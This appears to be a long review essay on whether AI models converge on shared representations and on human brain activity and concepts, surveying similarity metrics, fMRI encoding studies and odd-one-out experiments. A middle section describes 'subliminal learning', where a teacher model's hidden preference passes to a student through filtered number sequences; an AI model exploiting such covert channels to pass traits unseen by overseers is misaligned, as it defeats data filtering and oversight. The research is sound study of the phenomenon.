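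Missing detail in the captions explains only some of the gap. Koepke and colleagues gave the language models machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words for a standard collection of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. It reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models on RSA, which takes every distance into account, but 83–92% on CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest differences between items. Huh and colleagues had left open whether their low score reflected noise or real differences in organisation, and this result suggests that real differences explain a good part of it.

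They summarise this as agreement on categories without agreement on the fine order within them, but their figures show a little more agreement than that. Within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. Between whole categories it was 0.79, about the same proportion of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. It would be fairer to say that vision and language models agree less on fine order than networks of the same kind do, and that in very large galleries they almost never pick the same closest match.

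### Related items at different distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If networks do well on one and badly on the other, either difference could be the cause. The paper tries to separate the two.

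They needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*, which connects all the items with the shortest lines available without closing a loop. For the kitchen items in the earlier example, the vision network's tree runs apple–orange–pan–fork–knife and the language network's runs apple–orange–knife–fork–pan. Three of the four lines (apple–orange, fork–knife and pan–fork) appear in both trees, so the score is 0.75, even though the pan–fork line is three times as long in the vision network.

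Like the neighbour score, this score stayed above chance after calibration across the same 204 pairings of models and generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or line less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. About 85% of the original agreement remained with a tolerant setting, 35–39% with a stricter one, and about 5–6% with one so strict that a 1% mismatch reduced a pair's weight by nearly two-thirds.

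That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because hardly any two measuring systems would pass such a test. A rough calculation from all three settings suggests that two networks typically differed by roughly 10–20% on the distances between items that both treated as close. More importantly, the link between similarity and model size weakened as the test required distances to match more closely. Larger models increasingly agree on which things go together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on how far apart those things are.

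The claim that the agreement extends to global structure is weaker. Every spanning tree must include a line from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues calculate that these lines make up about 88% of the lines that the vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score. The models share more of the other lines than chance would predict, but nobody has shown that the number increases with model size.

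### Similar reading, different answers

The results so far concern how networks take in a picture or a sentence. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models also resemble each other in how they get from a question to an answer. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and checked some of the results on two larger models. They split each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the network would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

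If similarity does fall from 0.875 in the early layers to 0.274 in the deep ones, two robots could understand an order in much the same way and still carry it out quite differently. But these scores need a lot of caution. Usama and Chang did not calibrate their CKA scores, and with 800 problems and thousands of numbers per item, chance similarity could be large. Untrained networks scored 0.864 with each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, and the neighbour score showed the same pattern. The early-layer score may therefore reflect shared design more than anything the networks learned. The paper also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 0.274.

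Some independent evidence supports a milder version. Using the neighbour score, Herbst and colleagues found that two language models agreed most across their early and middle layers, and that the final layers did not give the best match in any comparison. This may simply be because the last layers prepare the output, and models that split text into different fragments have to prepare different outputs.

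Usama and Chang also claim that models encode whether they are right in similar ways but barely use this information. A classifier trained to predict from one model's internal activity whether its answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. They then deleted the part of each model's activity that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a broader test. A gap between what a network encodes and what it acts on would matter for alignment, but this experiment is weak evidence of one. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so the deleted activity may have carried too little information about correctness for its removal to change many answers.

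### A love of owls

Stranger evidence comes from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on what they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students of a cat-loving teacher may start their answers with "Purrfect!"

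Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when teacher and student started as the same network. That seems to count against convergence, because if all networks represented owls the same way, a signal that worked on one should work on the others.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love an animal pushes its internal activity in a particular direction. This slightly alters the numbers it writes, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers is pushed in nearly the same direction. In another network, the same concept lies in a different direction, so imitating the numbers doesn't push that network toward the concept. To test this, they pushed two models, Qwen and OLMo, along their own directions for ten traits. This generally made each model better at predicting text it had written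 under the influence of the trait, but helped less with the other model's text. The push made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Teacher and student don't strictly need a common origin for a preference to pass between them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the experiment on small language models that differed in one respect at a time. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, Pythia-160M, 97% of students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting values and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. Some preference also passed between models of different designs. In a variant where the student saw the teacher's probabilities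 for every possible next word, a common origin gave no consistent advantage. But those included the probabilities of animal names, and removing these sharply reduced the effect.

The signal does cross between networks, but it is usually faint when it passes through number sequences. A faint signal is still consistent with convergence, because the neighbour score, RSA and CKA don't change when every representation in a network is rotated in the same way. Two networks could arrange animals identically except for a rotation, and a push towards "owl" in one would then point somewhere else in the other. A concept found in one network therefore can't be used in another until someone builds a translation between them, as Jha and colleagues did for text embeddings.

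### What the shared patterns stand for

Even if two systems arrange their internal states identically, those states might represent different things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores show how networks arrange their internal states but can't establish what those states are about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state in an animal's brain usually occurs when the animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the second case is a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, then this one means "dog or horse in bad light", and the second case is not a mistake.

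The household robot has the same problem. Its network may have a state that occurs whenever a guest gets hurt. In the training data, people who got hurt also cried out and others rushed over to help, so the state could represent either injury or commotion. A second robot trained on similar data would probably have a matching state, and the two robots could agree perfectly on thousands of scenes without anyone being able to tell which meaning was right. Testing them on a scene where a guest quietly burns a hand would distinguish injury from commotion, but someone would have to think of that test.

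*Teleosemantics*, a family of answers to Fodor, ties the content of a state to its function. An animal's internal state means "dog", for example, because it evolved to help the animal deal with dogs. Networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also give a state its function, if the state reliably helps the system succeed. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should look at how the later parts of a network use a state and what role it plays in a particular task, as well as what it resembles.

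The objection is mainly aimed at the claim that networks are converging on reality itself. The argument from shared concepts requires only that the robot's state keep matching human judgements in cases the training data didn't cover, which people can test without solving the problem of meaning. But the objection is right that these tests can't rely on agreement between networks on ordinary examples, because networks that share a mistake also agree.

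### Fine distinctions and human values

Language models agree with one another far more than they agree with vision models. Herbst and colleagues measured both kinds of pairing with the neighbour score, using 1,024 items and ten neighbours:

| Pairing | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Vision and language model, Wikipedia captions | 0.14 |
| Vision and language model, captions written to describe the pictures | above 0.3 |
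| Two language models, Wikipedia captions | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models, Wikipedia pictures | up to 0.54 |

Two representations can be useful together even with a score as low as 0.3. The best pairings of separately trained vision and language models outscored CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Still, the most impressive agreement is between networks that learned from the same kind of data.

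This mostly supports the first premise if future AI systems are descended from today's language models. Such systems would have a lot in common, including some fine detail. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

How much the missing agreement matters depends on what people want to use the shared concepts for. There is good evidence for coarse agreement, which would be enough for a robot that has to tell guests from furniture. Judgements about values often depend on smaller differences. A hand on a guest's arm may be steadying her or stopping her from leaving, and a remark that is affectionate from an old friend can be cruel from a stranger. In a set of a thousand pictures, almost any network would represent the two scenes in each pair as similar. These studies don't show whether separately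 trained networks would also agree on the finer distinction within each pair, because none of them used scenes that differ mainly in whether someone is doing wrong.

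## Do better models resemble the human brain more closely?

Networks could all share concepts that no person has, so the argument's second premise needs evidence about people, such as comparisons between networks and the human brain. As models improved from weak to fairly good, they became better at predicting brain activity. It is much less clear that the best models are still becoming more brain-like, and in vision the trend may have reversed.

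### From a story to a brain score

A typical study begins by scanning people's brains while they listen to a story. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings of nine people who had listened to stories from a radio show. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood as a sign of which parts of the brain are active. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records one number for each every few seconds.

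Oota and colleagues gave the text of the same stories to language models and collected each model's representation of every word, read together with up to 20 words before it. A voxel's number and a model's representation have nothing obvious in common, so a *linear map* has to connect them. For each voxel, the fitting procedure looks for one weight per value in the representation, such that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the recorded activity:

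$$\hat{y}_t = w_1x_{1,t} + w_2x_{2,t} + \dots + w_dx_{d,t}$$

Here $x_{1,t}$ to $x_{d,t}$ are the model's values at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted activity. Blood takes a few seconds to respond, so the map also uses the model's values from slightly earlier. A map with thousands of weights can reproduce almost any recording if it was fitted to that recording, so Oota and colleagues fitted the map on 3,737 scans and tested it on 291 others.

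Researchers call such a map an *encoding model*. The *brain score* is the correlation between its predictions and the held-out recordings, averaged over voxels. Take one voxel and five held-out sentences:

| Held-out sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Recorded activity | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.5. Whether that is good depends on how noisy the recordings are, because the same person's brain responds a little differently each time it hears the same sentence. Even a perfect model could not predict the noise. The *noise ceiling* is the score that a perfect model would get. If the story causes activity with variance $\sigma_s^2$, each hearing adds noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, and the researcher averages $n$ hearings, then

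$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}.$$

Suppose each recorded value in the table is the average of four hearings, and the noise in a single hearing has 2.25 times the variance of the signal. The ceiling is then 0.8, and the model's normalised score is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. With only one hearing, the ceiling would be about 0.55.

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling because they can't observe the signal without the noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that the usual methods underestimate it in various settings. One reason is that some methods count consistent differences between people's brains as noise. An estimate that is too low makes every model look more brain-like than it is.

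A fitted map is also a lenient test, because it can give zero weight to model features that have no counterpart in the brain and rescale the rest. So a high brain score shows that a model contains information that also drives brain activity, but not that the model is organised like a brain.

### The evidence for growing resemblance

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, made the best-known case that bigger language models are more brain-like. They used recordings from three people to test models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). Brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, by about 15% over the whole range, or slightly less than 2% per doubling. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, replicated the trend. They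 found the strongest effect of size in the left angular gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, which are some distance from the areas that first process sound.

*Alignment between Brains and AI*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison, covering 594 vision models and 36 language models. Four people had looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner. Shen and colleagues gave the photographs to the vision models and the photographs' captions to the language models, then compared the models' representations with the brain recordings. They used CKA, which does not require fitting a map from one to the other. Among language models, similarity to the brain correlated at 0.89 with scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Among vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy at naming the object in a photograph, so accuracy accounted for only about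 28% of the variation in similarity.

Shen and colleagues describe the relationship as logarithmic, with diminishing returns, but for language models a logarithmic curve fit only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 80% of the variation rather than 78%. A bigger problem is that more capable language models are usually wider, and width alone can raise CKA.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before ability did. In language models, similarity stabilized after about a tenth of training, when scores on tests of language and common sense were only about halfway to their final level. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to ability. That is possible, but the models made much of their improvement without becoming more brain-like overall.

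In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used encoding models. They used brains to test the Platonic hypothesis. If models are converging on a representation of the world, and brains represent the same world, models should also be converging on brains. They conclude that larger and better models tend to match brain activity more closely, and that training on several kinds of data, such as text with pictures, improves the match more reliably. But because the studies differ so much in their data and methods, they treat these trends as qualitative patterns, not laws.

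One study in their review found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. The extra text did little to make those models more like the brain.

### A plateau in language and a reversal in vision

Oota and colleagues compared models from three families, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, to find the size at which the gains stop. They found that models with 3 billion parameters did about as well as the largest. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average normalised score, and both scored 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion model.

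This conflicts less with the logarithmic trend than it seems to. On Antonello and colleagues' curve, going from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters would add only about 4%, which a study of nine people could miss. The steep drop below 3 billion fits the curve less well, though, and looks more like a threshold followed by a plateau. Either way, making a good language model five times larger should improve its brain score little or not at all.

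The results for vision are worse for the premise. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared vision models with the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region that responds to objects. For years, models that recognised objects better also predicted the activity of neurons there better, but Linsley and colleagues found that this trend had reversed.

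*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that models on a public benchmark predicted these neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose to about 70%. Models at that level explained about half of the variance in neural activity, and more accurate models explained less. The same pattern appeared with a second set of recordings and hundreds of models from a public library. EVA-02, a 2023 model that beat people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a small model from 2019.

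Their explanation is that the best models recognise objects in ways that people and monkeys do not. In an online game, people had marked the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object. As models became more accurate, they relied more on other parts, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained models to rely on the parts that people had marked, those models became better at predicting the activity of neurons.

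Shen and colleagues took their vision models from the same public library and found the opposite trend. The two groups used different brains (human and monkey), different recordings (fMRI and single neurons) and different measures (CKA and a fitted map), and any of these could explain the disagreement. A correlation across all 594 models can also stay positive if only the most accurate ones have started to become less brain-like, although Shen and colleagues say that similarity kept rising among the most accurate models.

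*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) falls between these results. It trained over 600 vision models from scratch under controlled conditions, which removed many of the accidental differences found between models in a public collection. As scale increased, the models' similarity to the primate visual system rose and then levelled off, while their agreement with human behaviour kept growing. A model can evidently give more human-like answers without its internal activity becoming more brain-like.

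### Wide networks and untrained twins

The rise in brain scores may have little to do with what the models have learned. A larger model usually has a wider representation, which gives the linear map more values to combine and so a better chance of fitting the brain data. In the Pythia family of language models, for example, width grows from 512 values to 5,120.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, controlled for this by pairing each model with an untrained network of the same design and width, whose parameters still had their random starting values. The untrained network knows nothing about language, but its activity still depends on the words it has just received, so a linear map can find useful patterns in it. They compared the trained and untrained networks on two sets of fMRI recordings and three sets of reading times, at four depths in each network.

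The twins' scores also generally rose with size. Lin and colleagues subtracted each twin's score from the trained model's score to measure what training contributed. In 14 of the 20 tests, this contribution shrank significantly as models grew. On three of the five datasets, including both sets of brain recordings, it fell to about zero at a few billion parameters.

The twins might have been catching up only because the trained models had reached the noise ceiling, the estimated maximum score. Lin and colleagues checked this on two datasets, one of them fMRI, and found nearly all the scores below the ceiling. In one case, a 12-billion-parameter model reached or exceeded it.

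Other studies in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues suggest that brain scores depend on more than a model's width. Antonello and colleagues found that extra width without better performance could make predictions of brain activity worse. Another group removed specific linguistic properties from models' representations and found that these properties had contributed to the brain score. A third group still found similarity between models and the brain's language areas after accounting for individual words and the models' skill at predicting the next word.

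These answers show that learned content matters, but they don't show that it matters more in larger models. The most direct test comes from a study that Lin and colleagues describe. When researchers selected the same number of units from every model, brain scores did not vary with model size.

The subtraction has its own weakness. Suppose a trained model predicts a voxel because it represents the meaning of a sentence, while its twin predicts it equally well from the sentence's length. The difference between their scores would be zero, even though the trained model had learned something brain-like. Lin and colleagues only partly guarded against this. Every map included at least one simple feature, such as a word's position in its sentence, but only the maps for one of the five datasets included sentence length.

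Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that prediction scores can't establish resemblance by themselves, however large they are. Jia sets several further requirements:

- The model's values must predict better than simple features of the text and better than a series of decoys. One decoy is a set of random values of the same size. Another is the model's own values shifted in time, so that they keep their rhythm but no longer match the words.
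- The model's pattern of similarity across brain regions must resemble the pattern between one brain and another.
- Removing a particular kind of information from the model must harm the predictions for the matching brain regions.
- The results must come reasonably close to the agreement between brains.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed. Jia ran checks with signals known to be present to show that passing was possible. Artificial data met all four requirements, and recordings from one session matched those from another in one of the datasets.

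The requirements are sensible, but the result is weaker evidence about language models than it appears. A model's raw predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons, whereas most published studies start from clearly positive scores. Because the models mostly failed to predict brain activity here, the analysis can't reveal much about why they succeed elsewhere. Most of those comparisons also came from a single dataset. Jia says the result is not a general verdict on whether language models can resemble brains.

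### Taking the brain similarity out

All of this evidence is correlational. In an experiment reported in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) removed brain similarity from three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama) and measured what else the models lost.

The researchers attached a component to each model to predict people's brain activity as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of radio stories. They trained the component to make these predictions as accurate as possible, while training the model to make its representations less useful for them. The model also had to remain good at predicting words. A control model went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so its training caused the same disruption without targeting real information about the brain.

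Merlin and Toneva then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other skills. The models without brain similarity did worse overall, although they were still about as good at predicting words. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weak or inconsistent for GPT-2, where the removal had not always worked well. The average differences on individual skills were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Models trained to predict the scans *better* beat the controls in every setting but did not always beat the original models, so some of their advantage may have come from damage the procedure did to the controls.

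Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain similarity is necessary for linguistic competence. A more modest reading is that brain activity and performance on language tests depend on some of the same information. If a voxel's activity depends partly on who did what to whom in a sentence, then training a model to remove everything that predicts that activity will also make it worse at tracking who did what to whom. The same would be true of any system that understands sentences, however different it was from the brain in other ways.

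Oota and colleagues found support for this reading when they compressed language models by storing their parameters less precisely. The compressed models were worse at grammar and at following a text from one sentence to the next, but most compression methods hardly changed their brain scores. Apparently a model can lose much of its linguistic skill and still predict brain activity about as well.

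### Brain recordings of moral judgement

Most of these studies concern understanding stories or recognising objects. It would be more useful for the argument from shared concepts to know whether models resemble the brains of people thinking about right and wrong.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) made what they believe was the first attempt to find out. They used fMRI recordings of people who had read short scenarios and rated how wrong each action was on a four-point scale. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on these recordings, on a collection of everyday moral judgements called ETHICS, or on both, and measured how well each model predicted recordings it had not seen.

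Neither training on ETHICS alone nor training on both ETHICS and the brain recordings gave a significant gain. The largest model, DeBERTa, scored 0.271 before fine-tuning, 0.266 after training on ETHICS and 0.273 after training on both. RoBERTa's score fell from 0.173 to about 0.15. Adding the brain recordings didn't make the models' moral judgements more accurate either.

The study doesn't show that language models lack anything like human moral concepts. Its largest model had 864 million parameters and was already old when the study appeared, and the brain dataset was small. A more serious problem is that the models predicted the regions related to moral reasoning no better than they predicted visual regions, which the researchers had included as a control. The scores therefore probably reflected something general about reading the scenarios, and a measure like that couldn't have detected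 a change in moral reasoning.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) proposed that GPT-2 XL predicted some brain responses badly because it knew too little about emotions and social situations. Fine-tuning the model on social examples improved its predictions of magnetic brain recordings during the moments when people process language.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made six "experts" from each of several language models, in areas such as numbers, reasoning and social life, by either fine-tuning the model or instructing it to concentrate on that area. Each expert tended to predict the matching brain regions better than the other experts, including regions for social thinking that lie largely outside the language areas. Instructing a model to be an expert in something irrelevant,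 such as zebra stripes, did not have this effect. The advantage was modest, and more than half of it could have come from choosing the most favourable settings, but a significant part remained. Average scores across the whole brain barely changed, so studies that report only those averages could miss a real change in how a model represents people.

### Understanding an order and wanting to follow it

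Some researchers hope that more brain-like models will also be safer. The results on language are somewhat reassuring about whether models share human concepts. ARC worried that translating a machine's concepts into human ones might take a very long procedure, but a linear map is about as short as a translation can be. If such a map can predict part of the activity in a listener's language areas, then the model and the listener's brain represent some of the same things. A household robot built on such a model would probably interpret "Do not harm the guests" roughly as its owner meant it.

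But the people in the scanner were only listening. Someone who hears a story about a poisoning has to work out who poisoned whom, whether they sympathise with the victim or plan to copy the crime, and their language areas would do much the same work either way. A model could match that activity perfectly and still have any goal. Activity in the visual areas is even less informative about goals, since a guest looks the same to someone who wants to protect him and to someone who wants to rob him.

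Brain regions for social thinking seem more promising, but people also think about others' minds in order to deceive them. Sourati and colleagues made a model resemble these regions more closely just by instructing it to pay attention to social matters. This suggests that the resemblance depends partly on what the model is attending to at the time, which is different from its goals.

Even a match with recordings of moral judgement would not show that a model behaves well. The people in the study by Karpov and colleagues judged what others had done, and their answers had no consequences. A model that matched them would evaluate actions as people do, but it might not use those evaluations when choosing its own actions. Better evidence, which none of the studies above provides, would come from recording people as they choose between their own interests and someone else's, then testing whether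 the models that best predict those recordings also behave better.

The closest evidence comes from studies that compare models before and after fine-tuning meant to make them follow instructions or produce answers that people prefer. One study in López-Cardona and colleagues' review found that training on instructions raised brain scores by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit when it compared models of the same size. Shen and colleagues found that one fine-tuned version of Llama was more similar to the brain than the original, but that a version of Gemma trained on preferences was less similar than the standard one. If this kind of training makes models more brain-like, the effect is too small or too inconsistent to have shown up clearly so far.

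## Do models sort the world by the concepts people use?

Psychologists test which concepts a model shares with people by asking both the same questions about which things belong together. This is more direct than a brain score, which doesn't identify the shared concepts. Large models sort everyday objects much as people do, though often for partly different reasons. Researchers disagree about whether this similarity comes from the world itself or from human categories in the training data, and the answer affects how long the similarity would last.

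### From odd answers to dimensions

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, and says that people and models reliably pick the cake.

Whether people pair two objects depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), if the third object is a table, people might pair a tomato with milk because both are food. If it is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

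The largest collection of answers, part of a project called THINGS, has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. That is less than half a percent of the billion or so possible triplets, so researchers use a fitting procedure to predict the rest. It gives every object a short list of weights, none of them negative and most of them zero, and predicts that people will tend to pair objects whose weights overlap. Here are some invented weights:

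| Object | "Food" | "Drink" | "Furniture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| wine | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To get the similarity of two objects, multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the results. Tomato and milk score 1.5, and the table scores 0 with both. The predicted probability that someone pairs the tomato with the milk, leaving the table as the odd one out, is

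$$P = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{0}+e^{0}} \approx 0.69.$$

If wine replaces the table, milk and wine score 3.8, tomato and wine score 1.2, and the tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of about 85%.

The procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Researchers don't give it categories such as "food". They name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights on it. Fewer than 70 dimensions, including "animal", "food" and "red", are enough to fit people's answers. *VICE* (2022) introduced a version that also estimates how unsure people are about each triplet.

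People often disagree about which of three things is the odd one out, for instance when the three are lemons, a telephone box and a gazelle. Even an ideal predictor would therefore match only about 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

### The same categories, with less colour

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models that are now old. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They collected about 4.7 million answers from each model and fitted 66 dimensions to each set of answers.

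Many of the dimensions matched human ones, such as animals, food, electronics and transport. Sorting 1,112 of the objects into 18 standard categories by these weights was 83% accurate for ChatGPT and 78% for Gemini, compared with 87% for weights fitted to people's answers. Guessing would be about 10% accurate.

But some dimensions appeared only in people's answers, including "red", "white", "black" and "tubular". The models had narrower categories instead, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. The models seem to have sorted objects more by kind and less by appearance than people did.

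It is hard to know how much such answers reveal about a model's representations, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about which things people group together. It could give human-like answers by predicting what a person would choose, as ARC's human simulator would. Du and colleagues checked two open models by comparing the similarities implied by their answers with similarities calculated from their internal activity. The two correlated at only 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Agreement with people's judgements was 0.70 for Qwen's answers but only 0.42 for its internal activity. For Llama, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. The calculation from internal activity may understate what Qwen represents because it also counts irrelevant features, as CKA does.

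The answer also depends on how researchers measure concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three methods, which used lists of features, odd-one-out choices and similarity ratings of pairs. People's concepts had much the same structure under every method, but the structure of a language model's concepts changed with the task. For example, similarities based on a model's feature lists explained 89% of the variance in people's ratings of pairs, while those based on its odd-one-out choices explained 69%.

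Still, some of the likeness is in models' representations, not just in how they answer questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) calculated similarities directly from language models' representations and used them to predict people's choices about the THINGS photographs. The predictions were good, but less accurate than the maximum possible given how much people disagree with each other.

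### An "animal" dimension that responds to cages

Vision networks differ from people in the opposite direction. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. For each set of three pictures, they used the network's internal activity to find the most similar pair and counted the third picture as its choice of odd one out. Twenty million choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

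Two raters judged whether each dimension was about meaning, such as "food", or appearance, such as "round" or "green", without knowing which dimensions came from the network. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

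The network's dimensions only partly matched the names people had given them. Heat maps showed that the dimensions depended on the expected parts of each picture, and artificial pictures designed to strongly activate a dimension fitted its name. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the network with people picture by picture, its "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for some cages and pieces of mesh. In many triplets, the network and people made the same choice, but different dimensions produced it.

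The "animal" dimension is a real example of Fodor's disjunction problem, and a dimension labelled "guest" in the household robot could similarly mix guests with other things.

### Training models on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct the bias. They first collected human answers to three kinds of triplet and compared them with the choices of several vision models, before and after extra training:

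| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three items from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(A model can score above the agreement between people because the correct answer is the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share.)

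The models did worst on broad categories. Asked to pick the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they depend more on things like background colour and texture. One image classifier scored 36% on this kind of triplet, where guessing would score about 33%.

Fine-tuning a powerful model directly on the THINGS answers would quickly make it overfit and lose many of its skills, because the answers involve so few photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore first fitted a small adapter to a large vision model, so that its similarities matched people's choices and their uncertainty. They used this "teacher" to label ten million triplets drawn from over a million other photographs, then fine-tuned a range of "student" models on those labels.

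The students also improved on other tasks. When they had to learn a category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every model improved on photographs chosen because they fool machines, by up to 9.5 percentage points. On the broad triplets, the students' uncertainty correlated more strongly with how long people took to answer (about 0.5, up from 0.18 at best).

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from text as well as pictures, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models on the three kinds of triplet. They still did much worse than the students, so learning from language had not brought models of that generation up to the students' level. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) has since tried to bring multimodal language models closer to people using dimensions derived from human behaviour.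 Its test instructs the models to ignore the background of each picture, which should prevent some of the mistakes that vision models make.

Muttenthaler and colleagues call their student models "human-aligned", but they mean only that the models group things by similarity more as people do. For example, one model that used to place lizards near some plants now groups them with other animals.

### Does the likeness come from the world or from people?

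One explanation is that the world already has this structure. Animals share many features that help predict how they will look and behave, so any good learner would group them together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* leans toward this explanation and treats the results of Du and colleagues as part of a wider pattern that includes children's learning and the perception of smells.

The other explanation is that models copy human categories from their data. People wrote the text, chose the labels and decided what to photograph. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that language models organise concepts in much the same way as WikiData, a database of facts. It describes such databases as models of collective knowledge, and language models seem to pick up that knowledge from raw text.

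Organisms that live in the same world can still have different concepts. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that every organism has its own perceptual world, made up of echoes for a bat and temperature differences for a tick. People's concepts can differ too. Rane and colleagues point out that Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists meant such different things by "motion" that they could hardly have argued about it. A defender of the first explanation can reply that Newton's concept made better predictions, and that the claim was only about good learners.

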